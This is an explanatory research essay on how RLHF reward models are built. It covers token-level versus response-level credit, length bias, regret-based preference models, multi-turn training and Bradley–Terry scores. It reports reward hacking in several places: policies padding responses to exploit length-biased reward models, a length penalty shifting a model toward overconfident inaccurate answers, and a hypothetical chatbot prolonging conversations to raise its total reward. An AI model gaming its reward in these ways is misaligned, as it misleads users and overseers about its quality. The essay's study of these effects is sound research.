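History was clearly necessary for one behaviour, Hopper's double backflip, because the reward has to keep track of the number of rotations. Hopper learned it from 300 comparisons with a reward model that used history, but not with the memoryless one. A memoryless model had been enough for the single backflip in 2017.

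On some of the easier tasks, the two simpler models did better with answers from a program, which satisfied both assumptions by construction, than with human answers. People and the program often disagreed about the same pair, for example because a person considered which way the robot was heading. This is some evidence that human judgments break the assumptions, but the human answers came from Kim and colleagues, who knew what they were testing.

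### Why text nearly always satisfies the first claim

A reward that depends on earlier steps becomes Markovian once the state includes all the past information that affects the reward. Someone has to identify that information in a control task, but not in the token-level decision process, where the state already contains the prompt and every token written so far.

Any judgment $J(x, y)$ of a finished response $y$ to a prompt $x$ can be written as a Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. The last token gets a reward of $J(x, y)$ and every other token gets zero. The state before the last token contains the prompt and the rest of the response, so that state and the last token together determine $J(x, y)$.

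The same construction satisfies the second claim, since a sum with one non-zero term equals that term. There are many other ways to divide the judgment, such as giving each token the change in $J$ when it is added to the text. These changes also add up to the final judgment if the empty response scores zero. So neither claim rules out any judgment of the text. Both ruled out some judgments for Hopper only because its state is 11 numbers that don't include how many times it has turned over.

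The assumption that rewards depend only on the current step fits language better than it fits robots, provided that the reward model reads the whole text, as it has since 2019. The assumption fails when a judgment depends on something outside the text. Early and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden state, and both have counterparts in language model fine-tuning.

A person's judgment of a reply can depend on a fact that the person knows but the state leaves out. For example, two people send the same request for a quick dinner recipe and get the same reply, which includes peanuts, but one of them has an allergy they didn't mention. Or a user gets a correct fix for a program, but for a different version than the one they have installed.

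The other missing factor is the rater's state. A rater who has just read forty similar replies may be less impressed by the forty-first. In both cases identical text deserves or receives different scores, so no function of the text alone can match them all. A larger network with a longer memory wouldn't help, because the missing information is never in its input. Over several turns of conversation, the user can add some of that information to the text by mentioning it.

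### One decision or several hundred

If any judgment can be a reward on the last token, treating each token as a separate action may seem pointless. In the contextual bandit view, the whole response is one action with one reward, whereas in the token-level view, a response of 300 tokens is 300 actions, each of which appends a token to the text.

Ordinary RLHF mixes the two, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call a contradiction. The reward model learns from whole responses, as in a bandit. But PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, works token by token. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\rho$ for the starting model and $T$ for the number of tokens, it receives

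$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{for } t < T, \\[2ex] r(x,y) -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{for } t = T. \end{cases}$$

Each token receives its share of the KL penalty immediately, but the learned reward arrives only at the end. If a 300-token answer contains one false date, the score may drop, but it doesn't identify the date as the cause. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment.

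Rewarding each token and scoring only the whole response lead to the same best policy, as long as the token rewards add up to the response's score without discounting. But that policy may be much harder to find from whole-response scores. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) prove in *DPO Meets PPO* that, with a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that sees only one score per response may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. With the right reward for every token, it needs at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1, H\}}$ tries, where $\xi$ is small if an ideal model would concentrate its probability on few responses. With two tokens, a length of three and $\xi = 1$, this means four tries instead of eight. If $\xi$ stays fixed, the gap grows exponentially with length, so it is very large for responses of realistic length.

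The proof is less relevant to practice than those numbers make it seem. Its token rewards are the log-probabilities that an ideal model would assign, so they effectively give the learner the answer one token at a time. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already writes well, and never has to search through all possible strings. The theorem shows how much correct token rewards would help a learner starting from nothing, but not how to obtain them.

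### Token rewards inside DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO's loss can also be interpreted at the token level, although its derivation treats a response as a single action, as in a bandit problem.

Let $V(s)$ be the most that the policy can still expect to earn from text $s$ onwards, after subtracting the KL penalty. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of adding token $a$ and then continuing as well as possible, and let $s'$ be the text after adding it. In this set-up,

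$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \rho(a \mid s) + V(s'), \qquad \pi_{\text{opt}}(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the second equation and substituting the first gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(a \mid s)}{\rho(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The left side is the log-ratio for one token. The right side is that token's own reward plus the change it makes to what the rest of the response can earn. Now add this up over a whole response. Each $V$ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and $V$ is zero at the end because nothing remains to be earned, so

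$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t) - V(x).$$

$V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels, as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. The left side is $g(y)$ from the DPO loss, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. So the loss stays the same, and each token's log-ratio can serve as that token's reward.

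For example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of a token, that token's reward is about 0.07. If training makes a token ten times less likely, its reward is about −0.23.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, for any token-level reward function, log-ratios can produce the same preferences and the same best policy. This proof shows that DPO can represent such rewards, but not that it will learn them from data, because the comparisons constrain only each response's total. Moving 0.2 points from the third token of a response to the ninth leaves the prediction for that pair unchanged, so the network has to learn how to divide the total among tokens from regularities across many pairs. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) similarly argues that the best token-level policy is hard to reach in practice because the labels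 show only which complete response won.

There is little direct evidence that DPO learns sensible credit assignment. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. In a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters, the token rewards changed at the two errors and stayed much the same elsewhere. They describe this as a qualitative observation and give a few more examples but no measurement.

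### What finer rewards gained

A better test is to train on the token rewards. Zhong and colleagues first trained a model with DPO, then ran PPO using that model's log-ratios as token rewards, along with an ordinary reward for the whole response. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with a reference model's. Adjusted for response length, their method's win rate was 27.00%, against 19.47% for ordinary PPO and 17.40% for DPO.

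When they moved the token rewards to the end of each sentence, the win rate fell to 23.77%, and when they moved them all to the last token, it fell to 21.09%. In another version, they spread the DPO rewards over the tokens but subtracted their total at the end, so that each response's total reward equaled its ordinary reward model score. This version reached 27.52%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the timing of the rewards, and little came from a better overall judgment of the response. Their method also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

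Later results are more mixed. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divided the reward model's score among tokens using SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. On Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness, the single reward produced a win rate of 48.7% against the starting model, and the best token-level variant produced 57.62%. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 57.64% and 64.82%. But with nine token-level variants, the best score is partly luck, and four of them did worse than the single reward on UltraFeedback, including the one that had done best on Anthropic's dataset.

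Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether finer-grained rewards are better. People judge properties of sentences, such as whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate. A noisy judgment of a whole response contains little information about single tokens, so dividing it too finely may amplify the noise. Their method first shares the reward among sentences, according to how much the score changes when each is replaced, and then makes a limited adjustment among the tokens within each sentence.

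In their experiments on a 9-billion-parameter model, token-only credit was more prone to instability early in training than sentence-level credit, especially at high learning rates. Combining the two worked best. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the combined version won 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. It lost more often to the token-only version (41.6%) than to the sentence-only version (35.4%), so the results support sentence-level credit more for its stability than for the quality of the final model.

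Language models or reward models did the judging in all three studies, so whether people would notice the improvement is unclear.

Token-level credit is better justified when the task shows which tokens matter. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) studies training with several rewards at once on tasks such as writing database queries and calling software tools. For example, a reward for correct formatting may depend only on a few tags. The method assigns each reward to the tokens that determine it, and otherwise matches a baseline that spreads every reward evenly. It had the best average on all three tasks and all six models, and its advantage grew with the number of rewards.

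The gain can be small, though, even when the right answer is known. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward in a system that finds documents by generating their identifiers. With the same training algorithm, token-level rewards raised the share of queries with the right document ranked first from 39.10% to 39.60% on one dataset and from 48.80% to 50.02% on another.

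For open-ended replies, I think this evidence supports using token rewards to speed up and improve training, but doesn't suggest that single scores were a serious mistake.

### Responses of different lengths

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, so length could not affect a comparison. They also removed variable-length episodes, so no policy could get more reward by making an episode last longer.

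A language model determines when its response ends, so responses vary in length. If a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, adding the same constant to every token's reward changes how responses of different lengths compare. Suppose that two responses have equal totals, one over 300 tokens and the other over 200. Adding 0.01 to the reward of every token puts the longer response ahead by one point and raises its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%.

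Zhong and colleagues handle unequal lengths by treating the shorter response as if it continued with tokens that earn zero reward. This makes the mathematics work, but it also sets the value of stopping at zero, so adding any token with a positive reward is better than stopping.

A reward model that gives the whole response one score avoids summing per-step rewards, but it can still learn a length bias from the data. Longer answers often contain more of what raters want, so length partly predicts their choices, and the model can learn to reward length instead of content. The policy can then raise its score by padding its responses.

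DPO's reward is a sum of log-ratios, one per token. Rafailov and colleagues saw a symptom of this when they used beam search on DPO-trained summarisation models. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. Searching with five candidates improved win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became enormously longer and win rates fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers.

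### Corrections for length bias

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several of the remedies researchers have tried for length bias in reward models: balancing the lengths in the preference data, subtracting a penalty for length, and training separate components for length and quality. ODIN, which takes the last approach, discards the length component before fine-tuning the policy.

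In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, R-DPO, a variant of DPO with a length correction, raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 17.40% to 18.34%. SimPO, which averages over tokens instead of summing, reached 25.46%. But SimPO also removes the starting model from the formula, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

Length bias persisted in 2026, but in some reward models it had changed direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. For each problem they produced a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

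All five models showed a statistically significant length bias. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had been trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they often scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

Fein and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no retraining. They average the reward model's internal activations separately over verbose and concise answers, call the difference a "length direction", and remove it from the activations before the model computes its score. This reduced the bias in both directions without a significant loss of accuracy. The method addresses length when correctness is held fixed, a narrower problem than deciding how long a good answer to an open question should be.

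Correcting for length can also make a model worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the change. Their explanation is that features such as length and confidence are correlated with quality and with each other, so when one stops raising the reward, training pushes the policy towards another.

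Standard tests can miss this because they score a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, whereas training leads the policy to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, one that shifts the bias to another feature and one that overcorrects can all produce identical results on a fixed set, even when the tester knows the true reward. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward and measuring how length, confidence, flattery and correctness change in the policies' responses. They surveyed 30 published corrections for length and other biases, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias.

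## What raters compare: clips, single replies and conversations

A clip from a robot experiment is part of a longer run. The 2017 preference formula uses only the rewards inside the clip, but a person watching may also consider what the robot could have done from its starting position and where it is heading when the clip ends.

This difference matters for robot clips. It disappears when raters compare two replies to the same prompt, so the assumption fits single replies better than it fitted robot clips. The difference comes back when a reply is one of several in a conversation.

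### Partial return and regret

In the 2017 formula, the rater's choice depends on the difference in partial return $R$ between segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}(R_1 - R_2).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters respond to regret instead:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big),$$

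$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. Regret is the reward achievable from the start of the segment, minus both the reward the robot collected during the segment and the reward still achievable from its end. A segment without mistakes has a regret of zero.

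A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), gives an example from a task where a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two segments each have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 4 and 0. Suppose both start ten steps from the goal, and the robot takes two steps away from it in the first and two steps towards it in the second. In the first, the robot ends 12 steps from the goal, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. In the second, it ends 8 steps away, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The partial-return model predicts that raters will split 50:50, while the regret model predicts that about 98% will prefer the second segment.

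The two models can also rank the same pair of clips differently. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car loses points during its clip, so the partial-return model ranks the first clip higher.

The formula for regret above is for tasks in which an action always has the same result. Where luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues use

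$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average total reward from taking action $a$ and then continuing as well as possible. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is called the advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, and regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. This version judges the decision and not the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in the clip where the ticket wins.

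If researchers could choose how raters answer, answers based on regret can reveal which choice is better in cases where answers based on partial return can't. Suppose a robot can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is slightly better on average, but if the win is worth only 9 points, it is slightly worse. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases, so the robot can't learn from those answers whether to gamble. A rater who goes by regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option when the win is worth 11 points, and below it when the win is worth 9.

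Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, while those based on partial return sometimes don't. They also tested both models in simulations on 100 small grid worlds, training each on answers it had generated itself, and the regret model did better at every dataset size.

### How people judged a delivery van

To see which model describes real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the paths of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted one or two points depending on the road surface, while coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. The workers first learned these rules by driving the van themselves, with the points described as dollars. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs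 of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The average loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model. The partial-return model therefore gave the answer the person chose a probability of about 54% (as a geometric mean), and the regret model gave it about 57%, so neither model predicted single answers well.

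The van's position still mattered in a more direct test that held the difference in partial return constant. People tended to prefer the path that had improved the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The partial-return model's results relied on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

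This is decent evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but it comes from a small game whose scoring rules the researchers had taught the raters. The regret model also assumes that raters recognise good decisions when they see them. In the delivery game, bad moves were easy to spot, but the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to find. Raters who know little about a subject may not recognise even the bad decisions.

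### Why the 2017 method worked anyway

Knox and colleagues offer an explanation for why the 2017 robots learned so well even if people don't judge clips by partial return. When raters answer by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it learns an approximation of the advantage $A^*$ rather than the reward, because both formulas add up one number per step and pass the difference between the two clips' totals through the same logistic curve.

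Using the exact advantage as the reward gives the same best policies as using the true reward. Training can also be faster, because the advantage of an action already includes its long-term consequences. In 100 simulated tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage than when trained on the true reward.

This fits the Enduro result, where rewarding progress towards passing a car worked better than the game's own score. But it can't explain why some robots did slightly better with synthetic answers than with the true reward, because the program that gave those answers compared partial returns.

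Errors in the learned advantage can matter. The exact advantage of the best action is always zero, but comparisons between equally long clips don't fix the zero point of a learned one. When the learned function is used as a reward, a loop with a positive total rewards a policy for never finishing, while negative totals on every loop reward it for finishing as soon as possible, even when the task is to keep going. Knox and colleagues compared 1,080 pairs of policies. In each pair, one policy treated the learned function as a reward and the other picked the action with the highest advantage. Their performance differed in 75 cases, and this bias towards or away from finishing predicted which one did better in 73 of them. The equally long episodes used in 2017 avoided this problem.

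### Why the difference disappears for single replies

The two models make identical predictions when both segments start in the same state, actions have predictable results, and both segments end the task.

Single replies to one prompt meet all three. The two replies start from the same prompt $x$. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. After the reply, the episode is over, so there is nothing left to earn and $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero. The regret of a reply $y$ is then $V^*(x) - r(x,y)$, and for two replies

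$$\text{regret}(y_2) - \text{regret}(y_1) = \big(V^*(x) - r(x,y_2)\big) - \big(V^*(x) - r(x,y_1)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

For a news summary, the predicted preference depends on the difference in partial return, so it is the same whether the rater thinks "this is a good summary" or "this is close to the best summary anyone could write".

The 2017 clips did not meet two of the conditions because they could start in different states and usually stopped in the middle of a run. Starting both clips in the same state, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did, fixes only the first problem. The robots that walked towards and away from the goal started equally far from it, yet the models differed on them because of where the robots ended up.

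In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues moved to comparing complete replies to a shared prompt. This made the choice between partial return and regret irrelevant for tasks that end with the reply, such as summaries, translations and one-off questions. It is probably the clearest case of an assumption that fits text better than it fitted robots.

### Replies in the middle of a conversation

After most chatbot replies, the task continues. The user answers, often unpredictably, and that answer depends partly on the reply. Two replies to the same message still share a starting point, but the other two conditions don't hold.

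Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. A direct answer is usually better than a question, but here asking the user for details may be better. A rater who sees only the two replies can't easily tell which is better, because that depends on how the user would answer the question and how the chatbot would use that answer.

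Suppose someone wants to reset a router but doesn't say which model it is. The chatbot can guess the model or ask. The guess is worth 2 points as a reply and leads to 1 more point later, on average, for a total of 3. The question is worth nothing as a reply but leads to 5 points later. A rater who judges by partial return counts only the reply's own points and prefers the guess with a probability of 88%. A rater who judges by regret prefers the question with the same probability, because the guess has a regret of 2 and the question has none.

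Knox and colleagues point out that the usual way of training chatbots ignores this problem. Their examples are ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and an early Anthropic assistant, which all hold multi-turn conversations. The developers learned a reward from comparisons of single replies, then trained the policy as though each reply were a separate contextual bandit problem. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, so that nothing after the current reply counts. Knox and colleagues call this "an unexplained decision", since rewards in a task with many steps are normally added up over all the steps.

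The comparisons can't justify the choice either. A one-reply segment has only a first step, which is never discounted, so under the partial-return model raters would produce the same data however much they cared about the future. But $\gamma$ changes the best policy. In the router example, asking is better when $5\gamma > 2 + \gamma$, or $\gamma > 0.5$, so with $\gamma$ at zero the chatbot should always guess.

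Knox and colleagues then defend the practice by reinterpreting the learned score. If raters judge replies by regret, the score is an advantage. The guess scores −2 and the question 0, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The best available reply in every state has an advantage of zero, so the best later replies add nothing to the total, whatever the discount factor. Picking the reply with the highest score now is therefore the best long-term strategy. Under this interpretation, setting $\gamma$ to zero is correct, though the code and the resulting policy are the same as before.

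The defence is mathematically sound, but it requires raters to foresee how the conversation would go, which Lang and colleagues consider very hard. They must also judge each reply as if the chatbot will continue as well as possible. A clarifying question is only worth 5 points if the chatbot makes good use of the answer, and a weak chatbot might not. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a task with a delivery van on a grid, where they could see the whole map.

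The defence also covers only policies that choose one reply at a time. A developer who added up the same scores over a conversation would run into the problem with the zero point. If typical replies scored above zero, the policy could raise its total just by keeping the user talking.

### What training on single replies costs

A direct test keeps the training algorithm the same and changes only what each reply's score includes. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) did this in six simulated negotiations, such as selling a second-hand item or agreeing on a job offer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model played both sides, but only one side learned. A formula calculated the reward from the final deal, and a discount factor of 0.9 per turn favoured quick agreements.

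In one version, the score for a reply included only the reward it earned immediately. In the other, the score was the total reward expected to follow the reply, as predicted by a network trained on past conversations. Both versions then used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on one reply at a time. The results are averages over three runs on new negotiations. Each row uses a different scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

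| Negotiation | Before training | Immediate reward only | Predicted total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with two stakeholders | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training on immediate rewards improved the model in all six negotiations but did worse than training on predicted total rewards in five. The disadvantage was almost zero when price was the only issue. It was larger in three of the four negotiations with several issues, where finding out early what the other side wants can help.

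These results support the reasoning behind Knox and colleagues' defence. Optimising one reply at a time works well if the score reflects the reply's long-term value. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if a new policy's replies have at least as high a long-term value as the old policy's in every situation, its whole conversations are at least as good. But their scores were based on how conversations turned out, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rater's opinion of a single reply contains the same information.

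Lang and colleagues came closer to testing that, with a language model as the rater. They had one model play a teacher who didn't know how its student, played by another model, preferred to learn. One version of the teacher was trained on comparisons of complete lessons. The other was trained on comparisons of single replies, with the rater instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. After training, Google's Gemini Ultra compared the two teachers. It preferred the one trained on complete lessons 54.8% of the time for models with 770 million parameters, and 82% for models with 3 billion.

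The teacher model trained on single replies improved less than the one trained on whole conversations, but it still beat one that had only imitated example lessons, winning 79.4% of comparisons at the smaller model size and 70.5% at the larger.

In a third version, the rater saw how the lesson continued after each of the two replies, so it didn't have to guess. With a smaller model as the judge, the teacher trained on complete lessons still won 59.2% of comparisons with this version, close to the 60.1% it won against the version without continuations. Lang and colleagues suggest that judgments based on the current teacher's continuations go out of date as the teacher changes. If so, even a rater with perfect foresight wouldn't be enough without a continuing supply of new comparisons.

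### Training on other people's conversations

A mismatch between training and use can also cause trouble, and it is easy to confuse with ignoring later turns. Developers often take recorded conversations, treat everything before the last reply as a long prompt, and train only on that reply. The policy then learns to continue conversations that another model started, but in use it has to continue its own.

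*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) separated the two causes. Its method, REFUEL, has the policy generate a conversation, then goes back to a random turn and regenerates the rest from a different reply. The difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other in the long run. The method requires returning to an earlier point in the conversation, which is trivial with text, but it doesn't require a rater to predict how the conversation will go.

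They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 played the user for five turns, and an existing reward model scored the conversations. GPT-4 then compared the results with those of the original model on 500 test prompts. The table shows win rates in percent for REFUEL and four simpler schemes that use the same kind of update. A number below 50 means training made the model worse in GPT-4's judgment.

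| What the policy trained on | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded last replies | 51.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Its own last replies in recorded conversations | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Its own last replies in its own conversations | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn of recorded conversations, played to the end | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn of its own conversations, played to the end (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

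Training on recorded last replies hurt performance after the first turn. Most of the recovery came from having the policy write its own replies and hold its own conversations, which raised the average by 7.5 points without optimizing for later turns. Training every turn to improve the final result added another 2.4 points, but that gain is not very certain because the sampling error of a single win rate is about 2 points with 500 prompts.

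There was also a tradeoff between early and later turns. The policy that did best on the first turn, with 60%, was among the worst by the fifth.

In a second test, Gao and colleagues replaced the simulated user with questions from existing datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, REFUEL had a win rate of 82.8%, compared with 80.2% for training on the last turn of the policy's own conversations. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. The questions were fixed in advance and didn't depend on the model's replies, so the test leaves out much of what makes a conversation hard to plan.

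In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) report that optimising each reply can lower satisfaction with the whole conversation. They trained Llama 2 with different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, and had another copy of the model play either a child or an expert. The simulated user rated single replies, and a larger Llama model judged whether that user would be satisfied after five turns. Some harmful replies were acceptable as individual answers but made the conversation less satisfying. The system that performed best used the final judgments to learn which balance suited each user.

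This is weaker evidence against training on single replies than it first appears. Only the best-performing system could choose a different balance for each type of user. Each fixed balance worked well for one type of user and badly for the other. Part of the improvement may therefore come from treating children and experts differently rather than from looking further ahead. Rastogi and colleagues show the results only as plots.

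Language models played the users in all of these experiments except the one with prewritten questions, and they judged the results in all except the negotiations. The trained models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The evidence is fairly consistent that training on single replies makes long conversations somewhat worse than they could be, but the experiments didn't measure how much of the difference a real user would notice.

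Developers have kept to single replies because whole conversations are harder to train on. Jiang and colleagues note that coding and web agents can train on whole tasks because a real computer system responds to each action, whereas a chatbot needs a person to respond, and people are rarely available during training. Simulated users are hard to build and to check. Jiang and colleagues propose deploying the chatbot, recording a batch of real conversations, retraining on those and repeating, though they tested this only with a simulated partner.

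### Asking raters a different question

Researchers can also keep the algorithm the same and try to change how people answer. The 2017 instructions did this informally by telling contractors to consider only the events they saw. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods in experiments with the delivery van: displaying each path's partial return or regret, training people to work it out themselves, and changing only the wording of the question.

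The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage answers based on partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

They also ran two variations. In one, people learned a method in the delivery game and then applied it to a different game with a spaceship. In the other, the delivery game had tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. In this second variation, they tested regret and a third model, change in expected return, which is like regret but counts good and bad luck. For the third model, the question was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

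| Method | Target model | People (method / control) | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then change the game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
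| Train people, then change the game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the number worked best, but it requires knowing the true reward, and if that is known there is no need to learn one. Training people worked in the game they had trained on. Regret training did not carry over to a new game, which may be due to fatigue, since people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because even without training, people's answers in the new game fitted the regret model better than the trained group's answers fitted partial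 return.

Changing the question was the easiest method and had the weakest effects. In the game with tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards regret, though that wasn't its purpose. The groups were small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a significance test.

People trained to use partial return gave answers that matched the assumed model more closely, yet the reward learned from those answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. Raters who closely follow a poor model may give less useful answers than raters who ignore it.

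The models make the same predictions for comparisons of single replies, so the choice between them doesn't matter there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be useful for language models that have to plan over many steps. A developer could ask raters which reply is the better next move in the conversation instead of which is the better reply. But Lang and colleagues gave their AI rater much the same instruction, and the teacher trained with its ratings still did worse than the one that learned from complete lessons. Raters can be asked to consider the rest of the conversation, but they still have to guess what the user will say.

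## One score per response and the Bradley–Terry model

Whether raters judge a reply on its own or by where it leads the conversation, a reward model has to turn their answers into one number per response. The Bradley–Terry model makes three claims about those numbers:

1. Each response to a prompt has a single score, whoever is judging it and whatever they compare it with.
2. Preferences are transitive. If most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C.
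3. The difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one response to the other.

The third claim restricts the percentages as well as the order of preference. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A must be 2 points ahead of C, and raters must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A only 75% of the time, the majority still ranks the responses A, B, C, but no scores fit all three percentages.

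Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general condition. Write $L(A,B)$ for the log-odds $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the share of answers that prefer A to B. Scores that fit every pair exactly exist only if

$$L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = 0$$

for every three responses. In the example the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.1 = 0.9. A larger network can't remove this error, because the scores it would need don't exist.

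Scores can more easily match which response in a pair most people prefer than the percentage who prefer it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, barring ties, scores can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

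### Why game scores were safe

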